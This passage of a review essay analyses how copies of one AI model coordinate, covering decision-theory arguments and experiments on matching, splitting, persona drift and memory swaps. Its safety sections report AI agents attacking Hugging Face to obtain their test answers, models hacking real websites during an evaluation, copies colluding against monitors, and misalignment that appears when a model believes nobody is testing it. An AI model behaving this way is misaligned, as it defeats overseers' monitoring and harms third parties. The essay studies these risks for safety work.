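Cooperating is better when $3p > 5 - 4p$, which means $p > 5/7$, or about 71 percent.

Two fresh copies with the same context might be well above this threshold. After weeks of separate work, with different notes in their memory stores, the probability might fall to 0.7. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.1 and defecting 2.2, so the copies stop cooperating. This happens only because each copy has become a little less predictable to the other. Their goals haven't changed, since each still seeks the highest payoff for itself.

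The threshold depends on the payoffs and the number of players. For the letter game with 20 participants, the same calculation gives $38p > 5 + 38(1-p)$, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above about 57 percent.

It would be a mistake to read $p$ off an agreement rate. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability 0.9, using its own random draws. They make the same choice 82 percent of the time, well above 5/7. But if a copy knows these odds, its own draw carries no information about its twin's, which will cooperate nine times in ten regardless. In general, if the twin cooperates with probability $a$ when this copy cooperates and $b$ when it defects, cooperating is better when

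$$3a > 1 + 4b$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, the left side is 2.7 and the right side is 4.6, so defecting is better.

The copies might instead reason about the odds themselves. As Armstrong notes, identical agents that decide to randomise would settle on the same probability. If both cooperate with probability $c$, each expects

$$3c^2 + 5c(1-c) + (1-c)^2 = 1 + 3c - c^2$$

Each copy's expected payoff rises from 1 when neither ever cooperates to 3 when both always do, so copies that jointly choose their probability of cooperating should always cooperate. The case for cooperation therefore depends on whether the copies share a policy or their answers only happen to match often. Measuring only how often the answers match doesn't show which is true.

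Communication can also undo this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld observes that people usually have other evidence about how someone will act, which makes the evidence from their own choice less important. A copy that has already seen its twin cooperate gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, and it learns nothing new about the twin from its own choice. Copies that exchange messages or play repeatedly would need other reasons to cooperate, such as fear of retaliation.

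### Whether copies care about one another

The prisoner's dilemma depends on each copy caring only about its own payoff. Suppose both care about their combined payoff instead. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so cooperating increases it whatever the other copy does. Even a causal decision theorist would then cooperate, however alike or different the copies are.

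There are cases in between. If a copy gives its twin's payoff a weight of $\alpha$ relative to its own, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{5(1-\alpha)}{7 - 3\alpha}$$

At a weight of 0, this is the 71 percent from before. It drops to 60 percent at a weight of one quarter and to 45 percent at one half. Above two thirds, cooperating is better whatever the twin does. So copies that care somewhat about each other can keep cooperating after diverging far more than selfish copies can.

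Armstrong shows that caring matters even when the copies never interact. Someone tosses a fair coin and makes one copy of an agent if it lands heads, or two in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each copy may buy, at a price of $x$ pounds, a coupon that pays 1 pound if the coin landed tails. If the copies devote all their profits to one common cause, tails counts double because two copies buy, and the expected gain is

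$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2(1-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-x) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

They should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. Copies that care about the average wellbeing among themselves gain $1-x$ on tails and lose $x$ on heads if they buy at price $x$, so they should buy only below 1/2. The right price depends on what the copies care about, even when they agree about the coin and know that they will all decide alike.

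The most a selfish copy should pay depends on how it defines "self". A copy that values only its own physical continuation should pay up to 2/3, but one that would, after heads, count whichever copy existed as itself should pay only up to 1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is harder to define than altruism, and suspects that agents able to change their definition of selfishness would have a reason to.

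### Two opposite assumptions in safety arguments

Some arguments about AI risk treat all copies of a model as a single adversary. If the copies share a bad goal, a copy that writes code, a copy that reviews it and a copy that monitors the servers may all work towards that goal. Other arguments start from the claim that current models lack goals that stay stable across contexts. On that view, a copy in one conversation has no reason to help a copy in another, so the copies have no basis for a conspiracy.

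Treating the copies as one adversary is the more cautious choice when the danger is conspiracy, because a safeguard that holds against fully coordinated copies should also hold against copies that coordinate badly. But this assumption leaves out the danger that copies with rival goals will damage each other's work, as copies with conflicting orders have done in experiments. It also rules out some useful safeguards, such as rewarding one copy for reporting another. That can work if each copy cares only about its own score, but it fails if the copies share a goal that the report would harm.

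If models lack stable goals, copies in unrelated conversations are less likely to conspire over time toward a goal that none of their contexts mentions. But this is a much weaker reason to expect copies to fail separately. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that context-dependent misalignment, meaning bad behavior that appears only when something in a copy's context triggers it, can affect many copies at once because they often have similar contexts.

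Anderson describes two ways for this to happen. Copies can pass an idea or a habit to one another through messages and shared notes. Or many copies can meet the same trigger separately, for example in the one large code repository that a whole company uses. Neither way requires a copy to have a hidden goal beforehand or to wait for a signal. Anderson's main example is an attack on the company Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI agents, some of which cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

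A shared trigger can make every copy misbehave at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of reading something that makes it misbehave. If they all read different material, about one copy misbehaves on an average day, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is about one in nine million. If they all read the same file, no copy misbehaves on 999 days out of 1,000, and every copy misbehaves on the remaining day. Both cases average one misbehaving copy per day, so a test that runs copies one at a time would find the same failure rate for both.

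Copies can also behave alike while their goals differ. A copy that wants to finish a translation and one that wants to pass a security test could both benefit from more computing time or a way around a monitor. If each copy works this out again whenever it starts, the same dangerous behaviour keeps returning even if no goal lasts from one context to the next.

Anderson grants that correlated failures are less dangerous than coordinated scheming. Copies that fail at the same time need not share a plan, and some may get in each other's way. But he expects groups to drift towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit others. The Hugging Face case gives only mixed support for this, since that group kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to its own test.

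### What Anthropic assumes about its models

Anthropic's published risk assessments rely partly on assumptions about how far bad goals extend across contexts. Its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 listed "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and "limited context-dependent misalignment" among its findings. The report also gave "limited opportunity for collusion" as one reason to think the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. An April update on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a heading with the same wording.

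By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addressed context-dependent misalignment separately in its argument. It rates unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive (appearing across a broad range of inputs) as very unlikely. For unknown context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

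The definition of misalignment in Anthropic's report is also relevant to the Pando problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes it as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". This unit is smaller than an instance, so one copy can be misaligned at one step and not at the next. Anthropic treats the total risk as the sum of the expected harm from all such computations. Mowshowitz accepts this way of accounting for risk but doubts that anyone can calculate the sum. Correlated failures make the calculation even harder, because a thousand copies that go wrong together may do far more than a thousand times the harm of one.

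Anthropic also argues that it would probably catch harmful behaviour in time. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the argument in four steps: a misbehaving model would probably make many attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic could then limit the harm. Correlated failure, such as a thousand copies misbehaving at once, gives the monitors more chances to detect something but leaves less time to respond after the first alarm. The extra chances help only if the monitors don't all miss the same thing.

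Mowshowitz objects that "context-dependent" misalignment may be no safer than the pervasive kind, because the context could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Every copy in real use might then meet that condition, while copies under test would not. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice such misalignment, pointing out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. In three incidents the models hacked real websites, and Anthropic found out only through a later review.

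The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the risk report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning but could not test for themselves how often copies of its models fail together. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

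Anderson finds Anthropic's assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, but he thinks Anthropic underestimates failures that affect many copies at once where a company most depends on them. He also expects many of the assessment's arguments to stop holding as models become more capable and train more often in groups.

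## Experiments: copies that must choose at once without talking

When copies of a real model choose at the same moment without exchanging messages, they may perform far below the theoretical limits. Ballestero and colleagues measured this with 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. Each participant answered open questions on 12 topics, such as naming a city or a colour, under one of three conditions. In the first, there was no incentive and any valid answer would do. In the second, participants earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as a partner, and in the third, only if they gave a different one. The people could win a dollar, while the models' reward was only described in the prompt.

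The researchers asked each model every question 50 times per condition, starting from a fresh context each time. This gave 28,800 responses. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Pair | No incentive | Matching pays | Splitting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

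Copies agreed more than half the time even when nothing depended on agreeing. Incentives moved both people and models in the right direction, but copies still matched more than twice as often as people, and almost eight times as often when they should have chosen differently.

People differ from one another, so it is fairer to compare pairs of people with pairs of different models than with pairs of copies. When choosing differently was the better outcome, pairs of different models still chose the same option 9 percent of the time, more than twice the human rate. Most of the gap between copies and people therefore comes from running the same model twice, and the rest comes from similarities among language models in general.

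Individual models varied widely around these averages. The incentives barely changed the agreement rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was 92, 92 and 93 percent in the three conditions. When splitting was rewarded, copies of DeepSeek-R1 collided only 11 percent of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 percent. Models that reason at length before they answer were generally better than the others at splitting and about as good at matching. Oddly, copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when matching was rewarded (79 percent) than when nothing was (89 percent). All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well have different rates.

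### Why copies collide when they try not to

The models mostly understood what splitting required. Ballestero and colleagues used another model to classify their written reasoning, and when the models were rewarded for splitting, their most common strategy was to choose something obscure. This works against a partner who gives obvious answers, but a copy also looks for something obscure and often picks the same thing. When the models had to avoid their partner's letter, they chose Q 33 percent of the time. They chose September 30 percent of the time when picking months, and teal 27 percent of the time when picking colours.

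Most of the models could list close to 100 valid answers for topics that have that many. When the researchers had each copy write such a list and then pick from it at random, the agreement rate fell by more than half, from 27 to 12 percent. Uniformly random picks would agree less than 2 percent of the time, assuming lists of 100 answers for most topics, 26 for letters and 12 for months, so the copies were still bad at picking at random.

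A copy that picked from a list agreed with a copy that had the ordinary splitting instructions only 4 percent of the time, about as rarely as two people do. Giving the copies different procedures therefore worked better than giving both the better of the two procedures.

Copies can't try again after a collision in these games, but in DivvyBench, a test environment built by Yuan and colleagues, they can see that they have collided and try again. Two copies have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls. In the splitting version, a copy takes a ball only if the other copy doesn't choose it in the same step. In the matching version, both must choose the same ball at once. Mixed scenes contain balls of both kinds. An episode succeeds only if the copies take every ball. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, at temperature 0.7, with 150 episodes per version.

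Trying again doesn't help if both copies correct themselves in the same way. At temperature zero, the copies completed none of the episodes in which they had to choose different coloured balls, even when one was labelled "leader" and the other "follower". Both went for the ball that stood out most, saw that neither had got it, and moved on to the same next ball.

At temperature 0.7, labelled copies completed 40.7 percent of splitting episodes and 96.7 percent of matching episodes. When each copy had to predict its partner's next choice before making its own, success rose to 72.7 percent in splitting but fell to 86.7 percent in matching. The predictions were right over 90 percent of the time in matching but only about 30 percent in splitting, and seeing the partner's earlier moves did not make them more accurate. They probably still helped with splitting because even a wrong prediction can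 move a copy away from the ball that both would otherwise have chosen.

If each copy had picked uniformly at random from the remaining balls, the copies would have finished the splitting task about 98 percent of the time, since they had ten steps, needed only four, and could therefore collide six times. Both the plain copies and the ones that predicted each other did much worse than that, even though picking at random takes no intelligence. Random picking would do very badly at matching, however.

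### Telling a copy that its partner is a copy

A copy that knows its partner is identical could in principle give the obvious answer when their answers must match and choose at random when they must differ.

Ballestero and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt to describe the partner as another person using "an identical copy of you" instead of "another LLM". Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in tasks that rewarded matching and fell by 2.0 points in tasks that rewarded splitting. Both changes are improvements, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. With the new prompt, the models wrote more often about randomising in splitting tasks, and in matching tasks they looked more for an answer that any player would see as the natural meeting point. Models that don't reason at length, which had done worse at splitting to begin with, chose the same option significantly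 less often in splitting tasks when told about the copy.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that similar information had a much larger effect, which was harmful. Their main game, Cat and Dog, has two players who share all the points. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, or she can signal with a light on Bob's side without losing any points. Either player can also end the game, which earns 1 point if Alice does it or 0.5 if Bob does.

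The light does carry a message, but the players have never agreed on what it means. "On means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well. If Alice removes the wall, the pair gets $10 - 5 = 5$ points for certain. If she uses the light and Bob guesses correctly with probability $q$, the expected score is

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

which is more than 5 only if $q$ is above 3/4. Alice should therefore use the light only if she is fairly sure that Bob will read it as she intends.

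The standard prompt asked for play that would work with independently developed partners, and GPT-5.2 as Alice removed the wall in about 75 percent of cases. When Hayler and colleagues added that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself" in a different role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 percent of cases and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall more than 95 percent of the time with the standard prompt. With the added information, this fell to around 50 percent when the animal was a dog. As Bob, these models also became more likely to guess from the light.

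A light that is always on gives Bob no information. If he guesses anyway, he is right half the time and the average score is 0, whereas removing the wall would have earned 5. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it and its twin shared a natural code, but they did not, probably because the copy that sees a cat and the copy that sees a dog work in separate contexts. Each can decide that "on" naturally stands for the animal it sees. Identical weights guarantee that copies give the same answer to the same question, but a code requires them to give compatible answers to different questions.

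Some models do coordinate well with their own copies. Gemini 3 Pro did so because it consistently used "on" for cat, though it coordinated badly with other models. It can therefore be reasonable for a model to rely on a copy of itself, but it would need information about how consistent its choices are, and being told that its partner is identical doesn't provide that.

The two experiments probably give different results because their tasks differ. In the naming game, a player has no safe option and must rely on its partner whatever it believes about the partner, so extra confidence does little harm. Both copies also answer the same question in the same role, so they match if they have the same favourite answer. In Cat and Dog, the information makes a gamble look better than a guaranteed 5 points, but the gamble succeeds only if the copies' choices fit together across both roles and both animals.

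The fall from 75 to 5 percent is also limited evidence because it comes from one model in one game, while Ballestero and colleagues averaged over 16 models. Small changes of wording also shift behaviour in Cat and Dog. For example, the GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off". Some of the fall might therefore be a reaction to a change in the prompt's wording rather than to its meaning, although this is less likely to explain all of it because three models moved in the same direction.

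More capable models are not reliably more careful in this game. Under the standard prompt, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when allowed little reasoning, but removed it 74 percent of the time at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.2, removed it only 6 to 11 percent of the time at any setting.

### Learning from earlier collisions

Copies have more to learn from in *LoopBench*, where agents on a ring try to differ from their neighbours using only two colours. Each copy sees its own and its neighbours' past colours, and can write private notes that it gets back in the next round. The main experiment ran for 15 rounds at temperature 1, with five repeats for each ring size. A score of 100 means the ring had the fewest possible conflicts throughout, and 0 means no improvement on the start.

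| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Random baseline | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| Updating with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 clearly escaped the loop in which all the copies switch together, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano did not. But o3 was only a little better than the baseline of random agents on the two smaller rings, and a simple rule with a fixed probability beat it on all three rings. Its advantage over the random agents was that its copies almost never made the ring worse once it had reached a good state, while the random agents kept disturbing it.

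According to their notes, the copies usually began with a greedy rule of picking a colour that their neighbours weren't using. After several rounds of switching back and forth, some copies added a rule to wait one turn before switching, in case a neighbour moved first. Waiting broke the symmetry because sampling had given the copies different notes, so some held still while others moved. It can't break the symmetry if every copy waits at the same time. In one ring of five, three copies kept their colours while the other two went on switching, and the ring reached its best state one step later.

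In a smaller trial, GPT-5.1 found a better rule, in which the copy with the smallest ID number switches and the others stay put. This rule works without luck because the prompt gave every copy an ID number. The agents in *LoopBench* were therefore never perfectly symmetric, although most of them didn't use this difference.

A copy that can't discover such a rule may still follow one. Copies of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, failed on the ring of three without help. When the researchers put notes from a successful o3 run into their prompts, the copies broke the loop in two of three trials. That is a very small sample, but it suggests that an operator could easily fix the problem by writing the rule into the prompt before the copies start.

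### Which remedies worked

More randomness in sampling does little to help copies choose differently. Ballestero and colleagues reran their experiment with ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. The lowest setting raised agreement in all three conditions, as theory predicts. The highest lowered it, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people were still better at choosing differently. A higher temperature doesn't make a model equally likely to choose every option, so it still favours some, such as Q. Listing options and then picking one at random lowered agreement more, and a real random-number generator should lower it further, but none of these methods helps when copies need to make the same choice.

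Using different models has the same drawback. In the naming game it cut collisions from 27 to 9 percent, but it also cut successful matches from 72 to 53 percent. Yuan and colleagues paired their usual Qwen model with Gemma 4 26B and had each predict the other. Averaged over splitting, matching and mixed scenes, the pair succeeded 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for two copies of Qwen and 78.0 percent for two of Gemma. But with a more elaborate method of prediction, the mixed pair did worse than two copies of Gemma (74.7 against 84.9 percent). A weaker partner, Qwen3.5-9B, brought no significant gain with any of the existing methods. Mixing models therefore changes the team's ability as well as how similar its members are.

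Ballestero and colleagues also tried to make copies of one model more varied by giving each a persona with an age, occupation and other traits taken from the study's human participants. The copies then behaved somewhat more like people, but people still split much better.

The best remedy in DivvyBench was to give each copy a role tied to a share of the work. Yuan and colleagues call their method Theory of Scene. Before acting, each copy notes whether the scene and its role already settle who does what. It also notes whether each target needs both copies at once, one copy alone, or several stages in turn. It then orders the targets in a way the other copy can also work out, and takes the part of the order that goes with its role.

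The table gives success rates for this method and some others. In the last two rows, one copy saw the list of targets in reverse order.

| What each copy does before choosing | Splitting | Matching | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the scene | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predicts its partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Rejects arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Divides the work by role | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
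| Reasons about the scene, one list reversed | 94.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Divides the work by role, one list reversed | 99.3% | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Dividing the work by role succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, averaged over the three kinds of scene, compared with 71.1 percent for predicting the partner. It succeeded by making the copies differ only when the task required it. At the first step, the total variation distance between the two copies' choices was 0.78 in splitting scenes and 0 in matching scenes. For copies that only reasoned about the scene, the distances were 0.31 and 0.01.

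Reversing one copy's list of targets introduced a difference unrelated to the task. Each copy tended to start at the top of its own list, so the copies stopped colliding when they needed to separate, but they also never met when they needed to choose the same target. Dividing the work by role mostly still worked, because the copies often ignored the order on the screen and sorted the targets by name.

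The method still needs something that tells the copies apart. When both copies had the same description at temperature zero, they completed 0.7 percent of splitting episodes, however well they reasoned. At temperature 1, they completed only 11.3 percent. With the bare names A0 and A1 at temperature zero, they completed 92.7 percent, and with the role labels "leader" and "follower" they completed 100 percent. Names and role labels both carry one bit of information, so the small difference in success must come from how readily the model turns each into a division of the work.

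The copies got their near-perfect scores by applying a convention that the researchers supplied, since the prompt tells them to derive a shared order and divide it. DivvyBench also requires them only to choose targets. The method had a much smaller advantage in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share equipment. Agents using it served 1.67 times as many dishes as agents using plain reasoning, and agents that predicted their partner served 1.41 times as many.

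The row for rejecting arbitrary conventions refers to a remedy from Hayler and colleagues, a short text they call a coordination-friendly definition. It tells each agent to avoid any signal or assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. In Cat and Dog, Alice then always removed the wall, which cut the rate of serious failures from 53 percent to zero for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 9 percent to zero for GPT-5.2.

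In another of the games, the same caution can keep copies from acting. Two agents must cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. With the definition in their prompts, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast destroyed the bridge less often, but their overall failure rate rose from 14 to 30 percent as each waited for the other to go first. Any rule about who goes first is arbitrary. Copies that have to divide work need to share such a rule, and an operator can provide one more easily than the copies can guess it.

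### What one-off games leave out

The naming game and Cat and Dog test only a first meeting, in which the copies have no history and can't ask questions. Few real systems are so restrictive, so the collision rates in these experiments are closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice. Agreement in these games is also weak evidence of what copies believe or want.

Team size also matters, and most of these experiments used pairs. If each copy picks the intended target 95 percent of the time, two copies both pick it 90 percent of the time, but all five copies in a team of five pick it only 77 percent of the time. When Yuan and colleagues increased the team from two copies to five, the copies matched less often under every method except dividing the work by role.

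Copies that coordinate badly in a single round can still coordinate well over several. Hayler and colleagues also ran a ten-round game with the same structure as Cat and Dog, using coloured levers instead of animals and shapes instead of the light. Always taking the safe option would earn 50 points. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, which averaged −0.75 in the single-round game, earned 95.8 out of a possible 100, and copies of GPT-5.2 earned 82.7. Adding the coordination-friendly definition to their prompts, which had helped both models in the single-round game, stopped them from building a convention here: they took the safe option every time and earned 50.

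## Experiments: how memory and long interaction change copies

Copies that work together for hours build up long contexts of messages, notes and their own earlier writing, so the instructions at the top make up a shrinking share of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that these instructions also lose influence, so a model told to play a role gradually slips out of it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a result in which Llama 2 70B, an older open model, slipped out of its role within eight rounds of talking to itself.

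This kind of drift can make copies more alike. If one copy starts as "the optimist" and another as "the sceptic", and both gradually stop acting in those roles, they return to the same default character. To find out whether long interaction makes copies diverge, researchers have to compare them with a control group of copies that did not interact.

### Eight copies, with and without conversation

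*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) ran this comparison with groups of eight copies that had the same weights, system prompt and sampling settings. The main model was Qwen3-122B, a large open model. Each copy sat on a committee that had to divide a budget among five areas. The committee had $10 million for a community in one scenario, Greenfield, and $5 million to help a company adopt AI in the other, Riverton.

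The experiment went as follows:

1. Each copy received a private brief. In Greenfield, half the copies got data that favoured education, and the other half got data about wellbeing, green spaces and mental health.
2. Each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with budgets, rating each item from 1 to 5.
3. In some runs, the copies then talked for 30 rounds. The software split them into two groups that never met, and paired up copies for conversations of six turns each. It also kept notes on the conversations and fed them back to the copies. In the comparison runs, the copies had the same briefs but no conversations.
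4. Each copy filled in the questionnaire again.

The questionnaire gives a score $s_f$ for each of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. A copy's drift is the total change in its scores, ignoring direction:

$$d = \sum_{f=1}^{5} \left| s_f^{\text{after}} - s_f^{\text{before}} \right|$$

In Greenfield, the average drift was 1.680 with conversation and 0.762 without. In Riverton, it was 1.625 with conversation and 0.713 without. Conversation therefore added 0.917 units in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait on the five-point scale.

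This change is small but consistent. Each scenario had eight runs with conversation and five without, and in Greenfield every run with conversation had a higher average drift than every run without. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five puts the eight highest in the conversation group, so this result would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The silent copies drifted by about 0.7 only because they sampled their answers, which therefore varied slightly the second time. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero to remove this noise, the silent copies did not drift at all, while those that had talked drifted by 1.23 units in Greenfield and 1.09 in Riverton. This is better evidence than the headline figures, because the amount of noise depended on the brief. At the ordinary temperature, copies with neither a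 brief nor a conversation drifted by about 1.19 and 0.98, more than the silent copies with briefs. Measured against these copies, the effect of a brief and conversation together shrinks to 0.49 and 0.65, though there were only three such runs per scenario.

The researchers picked one copy in Riverton as an example because it was close to the average. Over 30 rounds, it came to describe the money for employee support as a "Human Readiness Shield", a phrase that echoed its group's consensus. It moved five percent of the budget from training to automation and another five from data infrastructure to employee support. Its extraversion score fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness score from 4 to 3.5. The same copy with the same brief but no conversation gave identical answers both times.

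The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The table shows how much conversation added to drift in the five models that had usable answers and eight and five runs per scenario.

| Model | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-122B | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.65 | 1.29 |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Copies of GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed, so it would be wrong to assume that 30 rounds of talk shift every model's answers.

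### What a copy does to itself by writing

Conversation exposes a copy to others and also fills its context with text. To separate these effects, Zheng and colleagues ran a version in which each copy worked alone. In each of the 30 rounds, it reasoned privately about the budget, reconsidered that reasoning, and then stated its current view. The software made notes for it as before. The copies made as many calls to the model as in the conversation runs but saw nothing written by the others.

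These solitary copies drifted by 1.450 units in Greenfield and 1.425 in Riverton, 0.688 and 0.713 more than the silent copies did, so writing alone reproduced about three quarters of the effect of conversation. Conversation produced the most drift in both scenarios, but the differences of 0.230 and 0.200 between it and writing alone were not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.143 and 0.392).

Most of the measured change seems to come from a copy having a long record of its own reasoning in its context, but other copies may also make a difference. The solo version had only five runs per scenario, too few to detect a small gap reliably, and the gap has the same sign in both scenarios. The researchers also matched the number of calls but could not match the amount of text. An operator who keeps copies apart to stop them influencing one another can still expect them to drift.

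### Whether the copies moved apart or together

The drift score ignores direction, so it can't show whether the copies diverged. Zheng and colleagues therefore also looked at which way the personality scores moved. Compared with the silent copies, the copies that talked in Greenfield became more extraverted (by 0.30 points) and more neurotic (0.36), and the average moved this way in all eight runs. Those that talked in Riverton became less agreeable (0.26, in all eight runs) and less open (0.36, in seven of eight).

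Much of the drift was in the same direction across copies, and the scenario seems to have set that direction. At temperature zero, the average Greenfield copy gained 0.34 points of extraversion and 0.40 of neuroticism, which together make up 0.74 of the 1.23 units of total drift. If the copies had mostly drifted in different directions, their gains and losses would have cancelled out in the averages.

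The paper also gives a variance ratio, which compares how much the amount of drift varied from run to run with and without conversation. The variance with conversation was 0.47 times the variance without it in Greenfield and 4.11 times in Riverton. The published averages for each run reproduce both figures, which confirms this reading of the ratio. The ratio doesn't show whether copies within a run grew less alike, because two copies can drift equally far in opposite directions.

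On the budget itself there is clearer evidence of divergence. In Greenfield, conversation raised the study's measure of divergence by 7.1 percentage points for education and 6.1 for infrastructure. Copies also predicted the budget of a member of their own group with an average error of 4.2 points, against 7.1 for a member of the other group. (They had never talked to the other group, so this isn't surprising.)

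The wording of the copies' stated beliefs suggests how the split develops. Zheng and colleagues measured how much vocabulary two copies in the same group shared, then subtracted the figure for two copies in different groups. In runs without briefs, where the copies differed only in whom they talked to, this gap rose in Greenfield from 0.027 in round 5 to 0.109 in round 30. It stayed flat for the solitary copies, and stayed at zero when all eight could talk to one another. Conversation made copies in a group more alike and the two groups less alike, though part of this is just vocabulary that group members picked up from one another.

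Role labels do less to keep a population varied than one might expect. In *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024), an early experiment with agents from a single model, the agents' language shifted towards their partners' during conversation, more for some assigned personalities than for others. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), agents with social roles changed their minds more often but swung back and forth around their starting beliefs. The roles barely changed the whole population's consensus, while using different models changed it much more.

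### Exchanging two agents' memories

If copies of a model behave differently because their contexts differ, then moving text from one copy's context to another's should move the behaviour too. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues tested this in a simulated society (*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, 2026). Fifty agents, all running on the same Qwen model, could post publicly, send private messages and join group chats, but had no task. Each had a fixed persona prompt and a memory store that it wrote itself. In one simulated world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

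The software saved each agent's state at regular intervals, so the researchers could question a duplicate without disturbing the original. They gave duplicates of twenty ordinary agents the authoritarian agent's memory store, and gave the authoritarian persona the ordinary agents' memories. Each duplicate then took tests with 105 measures. The table shows the average distance from the typical ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the farthest the authoritarian agent reached.

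| Persona prompt | Memory store | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | 0.90 |

Changing either the persona or the memory alone covered more than half the distance, and memory had slightly more effect. The two aren't cleanly separate, because a copy with an authoritarian persona wrote the authoritarian memories, so a copy that receives them also gets some of the persona.

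The researchers then swapped the memory stores and conversation histories of an ordinary agent and the authoritarian agent inside the running world, but kept each agent's persona prompt. For comparison, they also ran the world for the same 24 hours without a swap. Each agent writes a short narration of its thinking before acting, and the researchers compared the wording of these narrations. All 45 of the ordinary agent's narrations after the swap were closer to what the authoritarian agent wrote in the run without a swap than to what the ordinary agent wrote there. Likewise, all 43 of the authoritarian agent's narrations after the swap were closer to what the ordinary agent wrote in that run.

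The persona prompt therefore did not stop an agent from continuing in the donor's voice. This makes sense for a program that continues text, since the persona was a short passage above a long transcript in another voice. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because the authoritarian agent had already fallen silent before the swap, and the agent that received its history matched it by doing nothing for 24 hours. The agent with the authoritarian persona and the ordinary agent's history did become active again, but it took only 4 actions, compared with the donor's 49.

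A second swap of histories, between two active agents, is more informative. One of the agents, Leonard, had a regular partner, Mary, who sent his account 574 messages in the unchanged world. After the swap, she stopped writing to that account and began writing to the one that now had Leonard's history, but sent it only 30 messages. When the researchers swapped the two agents' persona prompts instead, each agent kept its own style of narration and mostly kept its habit of posting publicly or messaging privately. But each agent's level of activity moved towards the other's about as much as it did after the swap of histories.

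Alisch and colleagues infer that a safety constraint in a persona prompt may hold when an agent starts but weaken as its memory grows. That is plausible, but they tested personality and social habits rather than safety rules, and all the battery results come from one donor, one world and one model.

Memory can change how an agent uses its tools as well as how it talks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) filled agents' memories with preferences such as impatience or care with money, then gave them tasks where those preferences didn't apply. The preferences still changed the settings the agents chose for their tools. All eight models chose degraded settings more often, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. Two copies with the same task but different memories might therefore call the same tool with different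 settings.

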